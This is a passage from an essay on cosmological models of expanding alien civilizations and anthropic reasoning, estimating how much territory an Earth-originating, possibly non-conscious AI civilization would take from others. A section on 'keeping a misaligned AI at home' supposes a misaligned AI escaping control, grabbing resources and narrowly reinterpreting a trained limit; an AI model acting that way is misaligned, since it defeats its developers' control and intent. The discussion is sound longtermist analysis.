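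A civilization could also take resources and save them for later. *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, by Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, builds on the fact that computing takes less energy in a colder universe. In about 1.4 trillion years the universe will have cooled as far as it ever will, and the same energy could then power 10³⁰ times as much computing as today. A civilization that wanted to compute as much as possible might therefore claim its territory and go dormant, which the paper calls aestivation, after the summer dormancy of some animals. Ord notes that other researchers dispute the benefit of waiting, and that hardware may not work at such low temperatures.

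If the benefit of waiting is real, it weakens one reason to expand. By this estimate, a civilization could do more computing in the far future with the mass of the Earth than it could today by using the entire observable universe as fuel. A civilization that waited could therefore do a vast amount of computing without expanding, though more matter would still let it do more.

Latecomers gain little if the civilization that claimed the resources goes dormant. Sandberg and colleagues expect a dormant civilization to leave automatic guards behind, which might stop younger species from launching self-replicating probes. Those species would not lose the resources for good until the owner woke up and spent them. If the guards broke down before then, others could use what was left.

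Armstrong and Sandberg describe a similar outcome without hoarding. A government that wanted to stop dissidents from escaping, or feared what rivals might do with distant galaxies, could fill the universe with "police probes" and never use the territory.

Rivals might try to take the territory by force. Sandberg and colleagues think two mature civilizations would be about equally strong when they met, since both would have technology close to the limits of physics and similar amounts of material within reach of the border. An attacker has to ship its equipment across enormous distances, while a defender can use everything it has at home. A defender can also threaten to destroy what it is about to lose, leaving the invader with nothing. They leave open whether defence always wins, because an attacker can gather resources from an ever larger area and concentrate them on one point. The first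 to arrive keeps its advantage if borders hold. Otherwise, latecomers may win some galaxies back, but fighting would use up some of the contested resources.

Two civilizations with compatible goals could join forces instead, and even those with quite different goals might be able to bargain. Aliens who lived on starlight could use a galaxy for billions of years and still leave more than 99.9% of its stellar mass to machines that were waiting for the universe to get colder. The machines might accept this to avoid a war. Any space that latecomers recovered by force or by agreement would reduce q. If they recovered a quarter of the lost space, the loss of 0.64 in the worked example would fall to 0.48.

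### Keeping a misaligned AI at home

Developers could try to make a misaligned AI less likely to settle space at all, rather than hope it would turn out to be quiet or willing to trade. Riché proposes doing this by giving early AI systems a preference against colonizing space. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* presents the idea as part of "Plan B", a neglected line of work on what to do if efforts to prevent misalignment fail.

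An AI's lack of interest in space would not be enough to stop it from expanding, because almost any goal gives its owner a reason to acquire resources. Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet. It could still use matter from distant galaxies to build defences around the planet and computers that work out better ways of running it. Since each new galaxy would take fewer resources to acquire than the last, it might keep expanding long after the benefits had become tiny. Even a civilization that would be happy for the universe to stay empty might take it for fear that a rival would do so first.

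The wish to stay at home would have to outweigh all of these reasons, in an AI whose training had already failed to produce the goals its makers wanted. Training could still produce such a wish, since "don't settle other stars" is a much simpler goal than "want what humanity would want on reflection". But nobody has shown that training can reliably instil the simpler goal while failing at the harder one, or that the successors the AI designed would share it. An AI might also interpret the goal narrowly and send out machines that only stood guard, which would shut out latecomers just as effectively.

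The plan could also backfire. If developers couldn't remove the wish later, a civilization that was otherwise good would be stuck at home. In the worked example, stopping a non-conscious expansion gains 0.64 per unit of space, and wrongly stopping a good one loses 0.36. If the two kinds of AI are equally likely, the plan does more good than harm in distant space as long as it restrains the bad kind more than about 56% as often as it permanently restrains the good kind. This standard is not demanding, but it depends on the same uncertain estimate of q and on the assumption that aliens would use space as well as we would.

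Bostrom's argument has a physical limit. Olson (2022) points out that a colony is useful to its home only if it can send a signal back. For settlers travelling near the speed of light, seven eighths of the volume they can reach is too far away for this. At half the speed of light, about 70% is. Colonies out there can't help defend the home planet either, because an attacker leaving the same place at the same time would never arrive. An AI that cared only about its home would gain nothing by settling that region, so latecomers could still have it.

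This holds only if every colony serves the original home. If each new settlement had its own reasons to take the next galaxy, expansion would continue beyond the point where the founders could benefit. To limit expansion, a goal that kept the first AI at home or within signalling distance would have to hold in every colony, including those the founders could never contact again.

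## How many other civilizations would expand into the same space

The argument's third premise is that other civilizations would have used some of the space that machines from Earth took. Astronomers have never confirmed a sign of another civilization, so every estimate comes from a model of how often civilizations start and how fast they spread. Researchers check these models against the few facts they have, mainly the history of life on Earth and the fact that everything astronomers see in the sky looks natural.

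### Spheres that grow until they meet

In most of the models, civilizations start at random places and times, and each spreads in all directions at a fixed speed, so its territory is a growing sphere until it meets another civilization's. No rival can start inside a sphere, because its owner already holds the planets there. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2014) uses mathematics from the physics of phase transitions, where bubbles of a new phase form at random and grow until they fill everything.

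The models count only civilizations that expand, since those that stay at home would use so little that their number would not make much difference. Olson and Ord's *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021) calculates the rate at which expanding civilizations start by multiplying the rate at which civilizations reach humanity's present stage by the fraction of those that go on to expand. If one galaxy in a thousand produced a civilization like ours, and one in a thousand of those expanded, there would be one expanding civilization for every million galaxies. Biology and astronomy provide a little evidence about the first factor and almost none about the second. An AI that escaped its makers' control and spread would also count, and Olson lists this among the ways an expansion could begin.

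The fraction of space that is still open at a given time is

**g = exp(−X)**

where X is the expected number of expanding civilizations that could have reached a typical point by then. To calculate X, Olson takes each past date in turn and finds the sphere around the point from which a civilization starting on that date could have arrived. Its radius comes from the same integral as the reach of a probe in the previous section. Multiplying the sphere's volume by the rate of starts, and adding up over all dates, gives X.

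The exponential appears because a point stays open only if none of the possible arrivals happens. Suppose X is 2, the sum of a thousand independent 0.2% chances of arrival. The probability that none happens is 0.998^1000, which is approximately exp(−2), or 14%.

| Expected arrivals (X) | Space still open | Space taken |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 39% |
| 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 37% | 63% |
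| 2 | 14% | 86% |
| 3 | 5% | 95% |
| 7 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

This calculation includes civilizations that would have started inside another's territory and so never existed. Olson points out that these phantom civilizations don't change the result if everyone expands at the same speed, because a phantom's sphere always stays inside the real sphere that contains it and adds nothing to the space taken. With several speeds, a fast phantom could expand beyond a slow civilization's territory, and Olson uses a more complicated set of equations for that case.

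X grows with the cube of the speed at which civilizations expand. If X is 0.1 and all of them turn out to expand twice as fast as assumed, X becomes 0.8, and the share of space taken rises from 10% to 55%.

The formula's results are only as reliable as the assumed rate at which new civilizations appear. Olson tried rates from one new civilization per 100 cubic billion light-years per billion years up to 100,000 times that, which is about one per supercluster of galaxies per billion years. But he chose this range because it lets civilizations fill the universe on convenient timescales, so it isn't evidence about the real rate.

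### Hard steps and human earliness

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate from data how often expanding civilizations, which they call "grabby", appear. Their argument begins with an older idea about evolution.

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life. Biology and the burning of stars have no obvious connection, so this timing needs explaining. If intelligent life usually took much less time to evolve than a star lasts, we would expect to find ourselves on a much younger planet. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, the match between two unrelated timescales would be a coincidence. Carter preferred the explanation that it usually takes far longer than a star like the Sun lasts. In that case, almost no planets produce intelligent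 life, and the few that do tend to produce it late.

A hard step is an evolutionary transition expected to take far longer than a planet stays habitable. Carter's later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), calls such a step "against the odds within the allowed time". Popular candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and humans.

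If intelligent life requires hard steps, it is much more likely to arise on long-lived planets. Suppose it needs two such steps in a row, each with an average wait of 100 billion years, on a planet that stays habitable for five billion. The first has about a 5% chance of happening in time, and both happen in the right order on about one planet in 800. If the planet stays habitable for ten billion years instead, intelligent life is about four times as likely. In general, the chance grows as Tⁿ, where T is the time available and n is the number of hard steps. With six steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64, and increasing the time tenfold multiplies it by a million.

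On the few planets that complete all the hard steps in time, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, even if some are much harder than others, and the time left after the last step is about as long as the gaps between them. Hanson and colleagues use this to estimate n, the number of hard steps. Earth has about 1.1 billion years left before complex life becomes impossible, out of a habitable span of about 5.4 billion. If 1.1 billion years is a typical gap, there have been about four hard steps. Life first appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which would imply about twelve steps if that gap is typical. They use six as a cautious middle value and consider anything from three to twelve plausible.

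With that many steps, humans seem to have arrived very early in the universe's history. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last around two thousand times longer. If their planets can support life for even a fraction of that time, Tⁿ implies that nearly all civilizations appear there, in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues find that, for most of the plausible range, more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today. Even if no planet stays habitable for more than ten billion years, six hard steps would place humans among about the first 11%.

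One possible explanation for why humanity appeared so early is that civilizations like ours face a deadline. If expanding civilizations soon take all the available space, nobody like us can evolve in the distant future, because others will already occupy the planets. Any civilization that finds itself in unclaimed space must then have arrived early, as we have.

### The three fitted numbers

The model needs three numbers. The first is the power in the growth law, which comes from the hard steps.

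The second sets how often expanding civilizations start. Hanson and colleagues assume that humanity has some chance of becoming one within about ten million years, and that our place and time are not special. They can then treat today's date as a random draw from the dates when such civilizations begin, which lets them estimate the rate to within a factor of about two. The method works even if our descendants never leave the solar system.

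The third is the speed of expansion. If civilizations that alter what they take already hold large parts of the universe, slow ones should cover big patches of our sky, but we see none. Fast ones are hard to see for the same reason that latecomers do badly in Olson's border model: they arrive so soon after their light that most of those near enough to see would already be here. Hanson and colleagues conclude that expanding civilizations travel at more than half the speed of light.

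In their simulations with these fitted numbers, expanding civilizations control 40–50% of the universe's volume today. Each would eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and a civilization from Earth would meet its first neighbour in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. The wait depends on the settings. The middle half of simulated civilizations wait 0.5 to 2.2 billion years with six steps and expansion at half the speed of light, and 0.2 to 0.9 billion years with twelve steps and expansion at three quarters of the speed of light.

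The simulations end with every region taken. If that is right, neighbours would eventually have settled almost all the space that a non-conscious civilization from Earth took, so the displaced share q would be close to 1 and the third premise would be about as secure as it could be.

Expanding civilizations would still be very sparse, with at least 100,000 galaxies each. Quiet civilizations that don't expand could be more common, but probably not common enough for us to have any nearby. Hanson and colleagues calculate that fewer than about one in 10,000 civilizations could go on to expand if even one other has ever existed in our galaxy.

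### Doubts about the hard steps

The case for hard steps is largely based on evolutionary transitions that seem to have happened only once. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why such a transition might still have been likely.

One is that evidence of other occurrences could have disappeared. Plants and algae make their food in structures descended from bacteria that an ancestor swallowed more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had separately acquired photosynthetic bacteria within the last 140 million years. Biologists know of only three such species, compared with more than half a million species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost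 certainly not know about it.

The first species to make a transition can stop others from making it. The first oxygen-producing bacteria may have outcompeted any others that were still evolving the ability. The oxygen they released also destroyed the kind of atmosphere in which life had begun.

The remaining question is timing, which was Carter's original puzzle. Mills and colleagues suggest that humans appeared late because Earth took billions of years to become suitable for each stage. For example, if animals could evolve only once there was enough oxygen, the long delay before they did is not evidence that they were unlikely. On this view, geological change set the pace of evolution, and planets like Earth might often produce something like humans.

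They don't claim to have refuted the older model, and they acknowledge that it has a decent record. The five usual candidates for hard steps are fairly evenly spaced, as the model predicts, with the longest gap only two or three times the shortest. Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that roughly three to nine hard steps explain most of the facts he considers about Earth's history reasonably well, and that fewer would be enough if life spent part of the time waiting for the right conditions. This compromise seems plausible, but it makes the number of hard steps, n, less certain, and the earliness puzzle depends heavily on n. If there were no hard steps, long-lived planets would lose their enormous advantage, which would remove much of the reason to believe in a deadline.

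Losing this reason to believe in rivals isn't evidence that there are none. If intelligence evolves more easily than Carter thought, there should be more civilizations, and how many expand depends on their choices and abilities.

### Cook's failure to reproduce the result

Tristan Cook, who built the Center on Long-Term Risk's model, accepts the idea of hard steps but found that humanity's early appearance doesn't support the conclusion Hanson and colleagues draw from it. He disagrees with them about whom we should compare ourselves with.

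Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps by, in effect, comparing us with civilizations on planets that stay habitable for about as long as Earth. Our timing within that group fits roughly three to eight steps. But we aren't especially early in the group, because star formation is winding down and all its members will appear within about the next 50 billion years.

The argument that we are early rests on comparing us with civilizations on every kind of planet. If we use that larger group from the start, our arrival around a fairly short-lived star is evidence that civilizations need few hard steps to evolve, or that planets around long-lived stars are mostly barren. Either would make us much less early. Our earliness is a puzzle only if there are many hard steps and long-lived planets are habitable, and Cook argues that neither the larger comparison group nor the narrower one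 supports both.

Hanson replied in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, objecting among other things that Cook relies on Olson's formula, which treats the positions of alien territories as independent. As a result, territories in Cook's model differ in size only because some civilizations start earlier, whereas in reality some would also happen to have more distant neighbours. Hanson doubted that this made much difference, and Cook posted a further reply. The objection doesn't address the problem of the two comparison groups, which matters more.

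Cook's objection to inferring expanding aliens from earliness is persuasive, but it depends on the possibility that planets around long-lived stars are barren. For someone certain that those planets can support advanced life, earliness is evidence for expanding aliens. Cook's overall verdict also depends on which rule we use to reason from our own existence, since one common rule makes expanding aliens almost certain and another makes them unlikely.

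### A model without hard steps

Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, leaves the evolution of intelligence out of the model. The title refers to Michael Hart and Frank Tipler, who argued decades ago that self-replicating probes could cross our galaxy many times in its lifetime, so their absence here suggests that nobody in the galaxy ever built them. Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, asks what their absence suggests about the whole universe.

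The model has three parameters: the rate at which galaxies launch an expansion, its speed, and the earliest date at which one could begin. Kipping considers two values for that date. The cautious one is based on the oldest known rocky planets, which formed when the universe was about 2.8 billion years old, plus the 4.5 billion years that Earth took to produce us. The other is 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, which would be possible if some planets formed earlier or evolution sometimes runs faster.

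| Speed | Earliest start after the Big Bang | Galaxies per launch that leave the universe half full today |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of light speed | 7.3 billion years | 240,000 |
| One tenth of light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 million |
| Close to light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 billion |

The last two rows differ by a factor of a thousand because the result depends on the cube of the speed. Kipping's assumed density of galaxies puts about 5 billion inside the reachable universe. (Ord estimates 20 billion, but such counts depend on the minimum galaxy size included.) At Kipping's density, the last row implies that half of the universe would already be full if only about five civilizations had ever set out in each region the size of the reachable universe.

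In Kipping's model, the universe ends up partly full only if the launch rate falls within a fairly narrow range. At the half-filling rate, half of space is still open. At ten times that rate, X is ten times as large, so the open share is one half multiplied by itself ten times, or 1 in 1,024, and the universe is 99.9% full. At a tenth of the half-filling rate, it is only 7% full. A hundredfold increase in the launch rate, which nobody knows, therefore takes the universe from nearly empty to nearly full.

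In Kipping's analysis, an expanding civilization needn't kill anything to fill a region. It only has to transform the region so that it no longer contains observers like us, which a civilization of machines without experience would do. Observers like us would then live only in the gaps, whether those make up 99% of space or 0.1%. We therefore can't infer how full the rest of the universe is just from the fact that nobody has taken our galaxy, although Kipping shows that giving more weight to possible universes with many observers favours one that is about 63% full.

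Intelligence could evolve fairly easily, if Mills and colleagues are right. If one galaxy in a hundred has produced a civilization like ours, and 1% of those civilizations expanded at a tenth of light speed, there would be one launch per 10,000 galaxies, a hundred times the half-filling rate in the second row of the table. X would be about 69, and only one part in 10³⁰ of space would still be open. An infinite universe would still contain gaps, and we could live in one, but it is simpler to suppose that such expansions are much rarer or much slower. In that case, we might have many neighbours that stay at home, and a non-conscious civilization would take little space from anyone who was going to spread.

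Kipping models how full the universe is now and assumes a constant launch rate. That assumption is reasonable up to the present but not for the far future, when star formation will have faded and many stars will have died.

### What searches have found

A civilization that uses most of a galaxy's starlight would have to release that energy as heat, so its galaxy would look dim in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared. The main search for such galaxies, a survey called G-HAT, used data from NASA's infrared telescope WISE. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the survey covered 100,000 galaxies and found none whose inhabitants were using more than 85% of the starlight.

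This is good evidence that such galaxies are rare in our part of the universe, but it doesn't rule out civilizations that use a smaller share of the light. Ivliev thinks the result limits only how common "loud" civilizations are, because others might spread without changing how a galaxy looks. That would also undo part of Hanson and colleagues' argument. They acknowledge that if the changes are too subtle for us to have noticed, we can't infer how fast civilizations expand from an empty-looking sky. They suggest that astronomers could then look for faint circular borders on the sky at the edges of civilizations' territories.

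Even a loud civilization would be visible only briefly before reaching us if it expanded fast enough. If one starts a billion light-years away and spreads at half the speed of light, its probes arrive a billion years after the first light from its expansion, ignoring the expansion of space. At 80% of light speed the gap is 250 million years, and at 99% it is only about 10 million. The gap is shorter still if the probes need time to build anything visible. Olson notes that with fast enough probes and a long enough delay, nobody could see the expansion from a distance.

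In *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024), Kipping and Lewis observe that if we live in a gap in a mostly full universe, searches should concentrate on very distant regions rather than our own neighbourhood. But these searches can miss more recent expansion because the light left those regions long ago. A galaxy that looks natural in light five billion years old may have been colonized since.

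The position in 2026 is much the same. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) reviews possible signs of alien technology on every scale up to the whole universe. It treats as open whether astronomers will first confirm signs of simple life or of technology. It also rejects Hart and Tipler's inference that we are alone, because people have hardly begun to search systematically for probes. This objection is fair for small, quiet probes in our solar system, but weaker for a civilization that has rebuilt the galaxy around us, since we would presumably have noticed it.

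### Why the share filled today is not the displaced share

The displaced share depends on who would have arrived after Earth's machines, and it leaves out territory that others already hold. Hanson and colleagues' 40–50% is therefore not an estimate of the displaced share, although both are fractions of space that belong to others.

Olson's formula works for this too, with a different count of arrivals. For any region that Earth's machines reach first, the chance that somebody else would have come later is

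**1 − exp(−Y)**

where Y is the expected number of civilizations that would have arrived after the machines did. The displaced share q is the average of this chance over everything the machines take. If Y were about 1 everywhere, q would be 0.63, very close to Finnveden's 0.64.

Y can be much larger than X because most expansions are still at an early stage. A civilization that set out a billion years ago at nearly light speed has covered only about a billion light-years but can still travel more than 16 billion light-years farther, measured in today's distances. Combining Olson's formula with Kipping's constant launch rate gives a rough idea of the difference. The table assumes that expansions began 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, that Earth's machines set out today at the same speed as everyone else, and that no other expansions start after today.

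| Universe filled today | Share of its reachable space that Earth's civilization gets | Displaced share (q) | Share of that reachable space taken from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | 9% | 8% |
| 4% | 59% | 33% | 20% |
| 10% | 29% | 69% | 20% |
| 22% | 9% | 96% | 9% |
| 50% | 1.5% | over 99% | 1.5% |

So a universe that is only 10% full today could have a displaced share of about 70%. The values of q would be higher if new civilizations kept appearing, as they surely would for some time.

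The last column multiplies the previous two to give the total loss to others. It is largest in the middle rows, where rivals would arrive eventually, but late. In a nearly empty universe, a non-conscious civilization takes a vast territory, but hardly anyone else would have used it. In a crowded universe, its neighbours would have used almost everything it takes, but they soon block its expansion, so it doesn't take much.

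Crowding therefore raises the loss per galaxy but reduces the number of galaxies at stake. If aliens use space as well as we would, averting a takeover is worth only 1.1 times as much as averting a quiet extinction in the first row of the table, but about 25 times as much in the fourth, where far fewer galaxies are at stake.

The two possible worlds mentioned earlier, with median waits of 1.5 and 20 billion years, come from Cook's model. They show how much a civilization's share of space depends on others that haven't started yet. In the world with the 1.5-billion-year wait, expanding civilizations hold 22% of the universe today, as in the fourth row, but nearly all of them start between 10 and 18 billion years after the Big Bang. The universe is now 13.8 billion years old, so many of them are our contemporaries or haven't started yet. A civilization from Earth would get only about 0.1% of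 the space it might otherwise influence. In the world with the 20-billion-year wait, there are about 150 expanding civilizations in a volume the size of the observable universe, and one from Earth would get about half of the territory it could have had alone.

Worlds like the second are somewhat unlikely. When Cook varied the number and difficulty of the hard steps, the share of space that expanding civilizations eventually filled was almost always close to 0 or 1. The displaced share in the real universe is probably also close to 0 or 1, so an average such as 0.64 mostly reflects the probability that we have any rivals.

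## What our own existence tells us about the share taken from others

In the expansion models, the absence of any sign of other civilizations limits how crowded the universe can be. Our own civilization's existence is harder to interpret. Anybody who asks how likely life is to succeed must live on a planet where it did, however rare such planets are, so one success in one trial isn't clear evidence that the odds aren't very low.

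### Two rules and three hypotheses

Finnveden explains the disagreement with a simple example. The observable universe contains about 10²² stars, and we can suppose that the whole universe is so much larger that even very unlikely things happen somewhere in it. We then give equal probability to three hypotheses:

- Civilizations are very common. One appears for every 10¹⁰ stars, so the observable universe contains about 10¹² of them.
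- Civilizations are common. One appears for every 10²⁰ stars, which makes about 100.
- Civilizations are rare. One appears for every 10³⁰ stars, so a region the size of the observable universe has only a one in 100 million chance of containing any.

Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were randomly selected from all the observers who actually exist. In all three hypotheses, civilizations like ours exist somewhere, and every such civilization finds that life arose on its own planet. Our making the same discovery therefore does not favor any hypothesis, and each keeps its probability of one third.

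The self-indication assumption is the rule that we should reason as if we were a random member of all possible observers, which favours worlds with many observers. For every civilization like ours in a universe where such civilizations are rare, there are 10¹⁰ in a universe where they are common and 10²⁰ in one where they are very common. The rule raises the probabilities of the second and third universes, relative to the first, by these same factors.

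The empty sky then rules out the hypothesis that civilizations are very common. Even if only one in a million of the 10¹² could have reached us by now, we would expect a million arrivals, and the chance of no arrivals would be exp(−1,000,000). An extra weight of 10¹⁰ cannot make up for that. An empty sky isn't very surprising if there are only 100 civilizations, many of them too far away or too recent to have reached us.

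| Hypothesis | Self-sampling, before the silent sky | Self-sampling, after | Self-indication, before the silent sky | Self-indication, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | 1/3 | 0 | almost 1 | 0 |
| Common | 1/3 | about 1/2 | 10⁻¹⁰ | almost 1 |
| Rare | 1/3 | about 1/2 | 10⁻²⁰ | about 10⁻¹⁰ |

Both rules have problems. Finnveden defends self-indication by pointing out that it gives the same answer we would reach if we had picked out the young Earth in advance and then watched life appear on it. But if one theory predicts a trillion times as many observers as another, self-indication favors it by a factor of a trillion before anyone has done an experiment. Self-sampling avoids this, but its answers depend on which observers we compare ourselves with, as in Cook's dispute with Hanson and colleagues. It's also unclear how to apply either rule to an infinite universe, which ours may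 be.

Olson and Ord work out some other odd consequences of self-indication. In their model, the number of civilizations that see what we see is proportional to the rate at which civilizations appear multiplied by the fraction of space still open. Both can be high only if few civilizations expand or they expand slowly. Suppose we start out thinking the top practical speed is equally likely to be 10% or 90% of the speed of light. Under self-indication, we would then be 99.9% sure it is 10%, because slower expansion leaves room for several hundred times as many civilizations like ours.

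Olson and Ord treat this as a prediction engineers can test. If very fast spacecraft prove practical, either the rule or the model is flawed. The same reasoning lowers the chance that a civilization from Earth ever expands, and so lowers the factor p in the formula for the value of expansion.

### Weights for decisions

A third approach keeps the same probabilities but changes how we use them. Its best-known version is Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory. Someone who follows this theory can see no sign of other civilizations and still think it equally likely that civilizations are common or rare. But in a universe where they are common, 10¹⁰ times as many copies of this person face the same decision, and they all decide the same way.

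Suppose each copy has to choose between two projects. The first gains 1 unit of value if civilizations are common, and the second gains 1,000 units if they are rare. The two cases are equally likely, but there are 10¹⁰ times as many copies if civilizations are common. Someone who adds up the value over all copies should therefore choose the first project, by a factor of ten million. Someone who counted only one copy's gain would favor the second by a factor of a thousand.

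This person acts as if civilizations were almost certainly common, while still thinking the odds are even. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls such weights "wagers" to distinguish them from probabilities. They depend on our caring about total value and counting our copies' choices as results of our own, although we don't cause them. Someone who counts only what they cause would choose the project suited to a universe where civilizations are rare. Someone who cares about the average across all civilizations might do the same, since each one affects the average more when there are few.

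The distinction matters here because estimating how much aliens would lose in expectation requires probabilities, but a decision about whether to work on AI safety or pandemics might use weights. Those weights can be large even if the person using them thinks there are probably no aliens to displace.

### How Finnveden gets 64%

Finnveden's 2019 estimate follows the same steps as the example, but uses a continuous range of possibilities instead of three. The unknown quantity is f, the fraction of Earth-like planets that ever produce an expanding civilization. It is the product of the fraction of these planets that develop life, the fraction of those that develop a civilization, and the fraction of those civilizations that settle other galaxies.

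Finnveden deliberately starts from assumptions that make aliens unlikely. The median estimate is that life arises on one in 10¹⁰⁰ planets, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. Finnveden spreads the chance that life leads to a civilization evenly over the powers of ten from one in a thousand to certainty, and does the same for the chance that a civilization expands, starting from one in ten thousand.

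We see no sign that a civilization from elsewhere has reached our galaxy. At 80% of the speed of light, civilizations from about 1.74 × 10¹⁶ Earth-like planets could have arrived by now. If f is the fraction of such planets that produce a civilization that spreads through space, the chance that none arrived is approximately exp(−f × 1.74 × 10¹⁶). The lack of arrivals therefore rules out values of f above about 10⁻¹⁵ but hardly affects values below 10⁻²⁰.

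Then Finnveden multiplies the result by the number of civilizations like ours that each possibility implies. That number grows with the chance of life and the chance of civilization, but not with the chance of expansion, since what civilizations do later doesn't affect whether they appear. After this step, the median of f is 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ and the most likely value is 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷.

It seems strange that such vague assumptions lead to such a precise number, but the mathematics is simple. Let X again be the expected number of civilizations that could have reached us by now. The anthropic weight grows in proportion to X, while the chance of a silent sky falls as exp(−X). If we spread our initial beliefs evenly over powers of ten, the combined weight of each power of ten is proportional to

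**X · exp(−X)**

This is about 0.01 when X is 0.01, peaks at 0.37 when X is 1, and falls to 0.0005 when X is 10. The favoured universe is therefore one in which we would expect about one arrival by now but by chance have had none. Finnveden's numbers fit this, because 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ multiplied by 1.74 × 10¹⁶ is 0.97. It also explains why Kipping's observer-weighted universe is 63% full, which is the share taken when X is 1.

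The starting assumptions about how often life arises barely affect the estimate of f. When Finnveden changed the middle case from one origin of life per 10¹⁰⁰ planets to one per planet, the median of f moved from 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁷. The argument requires only a reasonable initial chance that f lies between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁵.

The last step is a simulation of a sphere 40 billion light-years in radius, with 100,000 random points representing its roughly 400 billion galaxies. It runs from the Big Bang until the universe is about 60 billion years old. Civilizations start at random, at a rate that depends on f and on how many planets are the right age, and spread at 80% of the speed of light. The simulation leaves out any that would have reached Earth before today. Finnveden then compares when another civilization first reaches each point with when probes leaving Earth now would arrive.

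At the median value of f, Earth's probes are first to only 0.5% of the space they can reach, and others would eventually have settled almost all of that 0.5%. Earth gets a far larger share when civilizations are sparser. Averaged over all values of f, using their anthropic weights, Earth's civilization gets about 5% of its reachable universe. Others would have settled 64% of that 5%, and the other 36% would have stayed empty. Finnveden rounds the 64% to about 70% in the summary.

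The result changes moderately with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Displaced share |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| Earth-like planets form earlier and civilizations evolve faster | 49% |
| Probes never stop to regain speed | 51% |
| We could see distant civilizations, and they spread at half the speed of light | 56% |
| Civilizations take 2 to 4.55 billion years to evolve | 60% |
| Civilizations take 4.55 to 8 billion years to evolve | 73% |
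| Earth-like planets form later and civilizations evolve more slowly | 81% |

Some of these variants deserve more weight than others because they imply more civilizations like ours, or larger territories for them. Finnveden estimates that later planet formation deserves about 7.5 times the weight of the main version, which deserves about six times the weight of earlier formation. If the three were equally plausible to begin with, the weighted average share would be about 78%. This is a reason to expect a share somewhat above 64%, unless astronomers have good evidence against later formation.

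The rough model behind the last table in the previous section gives a partial check on Finnveden's simulation. If beliefs are spread evenly over powers of ten, self-indication makes every level of fullness today, from 0% to 100%, equally likely. Averaging the table over those levels gives Earth's civilization about 9% of its reachable universe and a displaced share of slightly more than half. The table leaves out civilizations that have yet to start, so it makes sense that the simulation gives Earth less territory and a larger displaced share.

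Finnveden favours anthropic decision theory and so treats the 5% and the 64% as weights for decisions. Someone who accepts self-indication would treat the same numbers as forecasts, and someone who rejects both approaches would not treat them as either.

### How likely we are to be alone

Cook compared these approaches in a 2022 model for the Center on Long-Term Risk. The model has eight uncertain quantities, including the number of hard steps, how long planets can stay habitable, and how fast civilizations expand. Cook started from three sets of beliefs about how easily civilizations evolve. The middle set gives about even odds that fewer than one would appear in a region the size of the observable universe. He then accounted for when humanity appeared, how long Earth has been and will stay habitable, and the absence of any expanding civilizations that we can see.

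The table shows the resulting chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The rows for the decision-based approach give weights.

| Approach | Civilizations evolve easily | Middle prior | Civilizations rarely evolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Decision-based, total value | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Self-sampling among civilizations at our stage | 64% | 85% | 92% |
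| Self-sampling among all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |
| Decision-based, average value | 70% | 89% | 94% |

The choice of rule therefore matters much more than the starting beliefs. With self-sampling, optimism about life lowers the chance that we are alone by only about 20 percentage points. Switching from self-sampling to self-indication lowers it from 85% or more to almost nothing.

The self-sampling results are less secure than the others because, like Cook's objection to Hanson and colleagues, they depend on the possibility that planets around long-lived stars are barren. Self-sampling very strongly favours that possibility. In one test, Cook started with a 0.3% chance that no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years. Self-sampling raised this to 55%, and the chance of being alone was still 58%.

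Astronomers might eventually settle the matter. In another test, Cook assumed that any limit on habitability is at least 30 billion years and spread his other beliefs evenly over wide ranges. This gave a 59% chance that we are alone. The chance was 40% if our only evidence is that nobody has taken our region, and not that we see nobody anywhere.

Cook's results also show that the prospect of war or trade between civilizations can change how much weight a crowded universe should get in our decisions, even though it doesn't change the probability that aliens exist. If expanding civilizations will fight over territory and waste much of it, less is at stake in a crowded universe, so someone who adds up total value should give crowded universes less weight. If war is likely enough, they should act as if we were alone. Someone who cares about average value should give crowded universes more weight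 if very profitable trade with aliens is possible, because influence over that trade raises the stakes.

### From being alone to the displaced share

In 2025 Riché used Cook's and Finnveden's results to estimate what share of the territory settled by a civilization from Earth would otherwise be settled by others. Riché's best guess, based on Cook's model, is 84%, which is approximate because Riché measured it from the areas in one of Cook's graphs. The conservative estimate is Finnveden's 64%. Both figures apply to someone who cares about total value and counts the choices of their exact copies as well as their own.

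Under self-indication, the figure from Cook's model rises to about 90% if we count every possible Earth equally. Weighting each Earth by the size of its territory gives a lower figure because sparse universes then count for more. This is the right weighting because the value formula multiplies the displaced share by territory.

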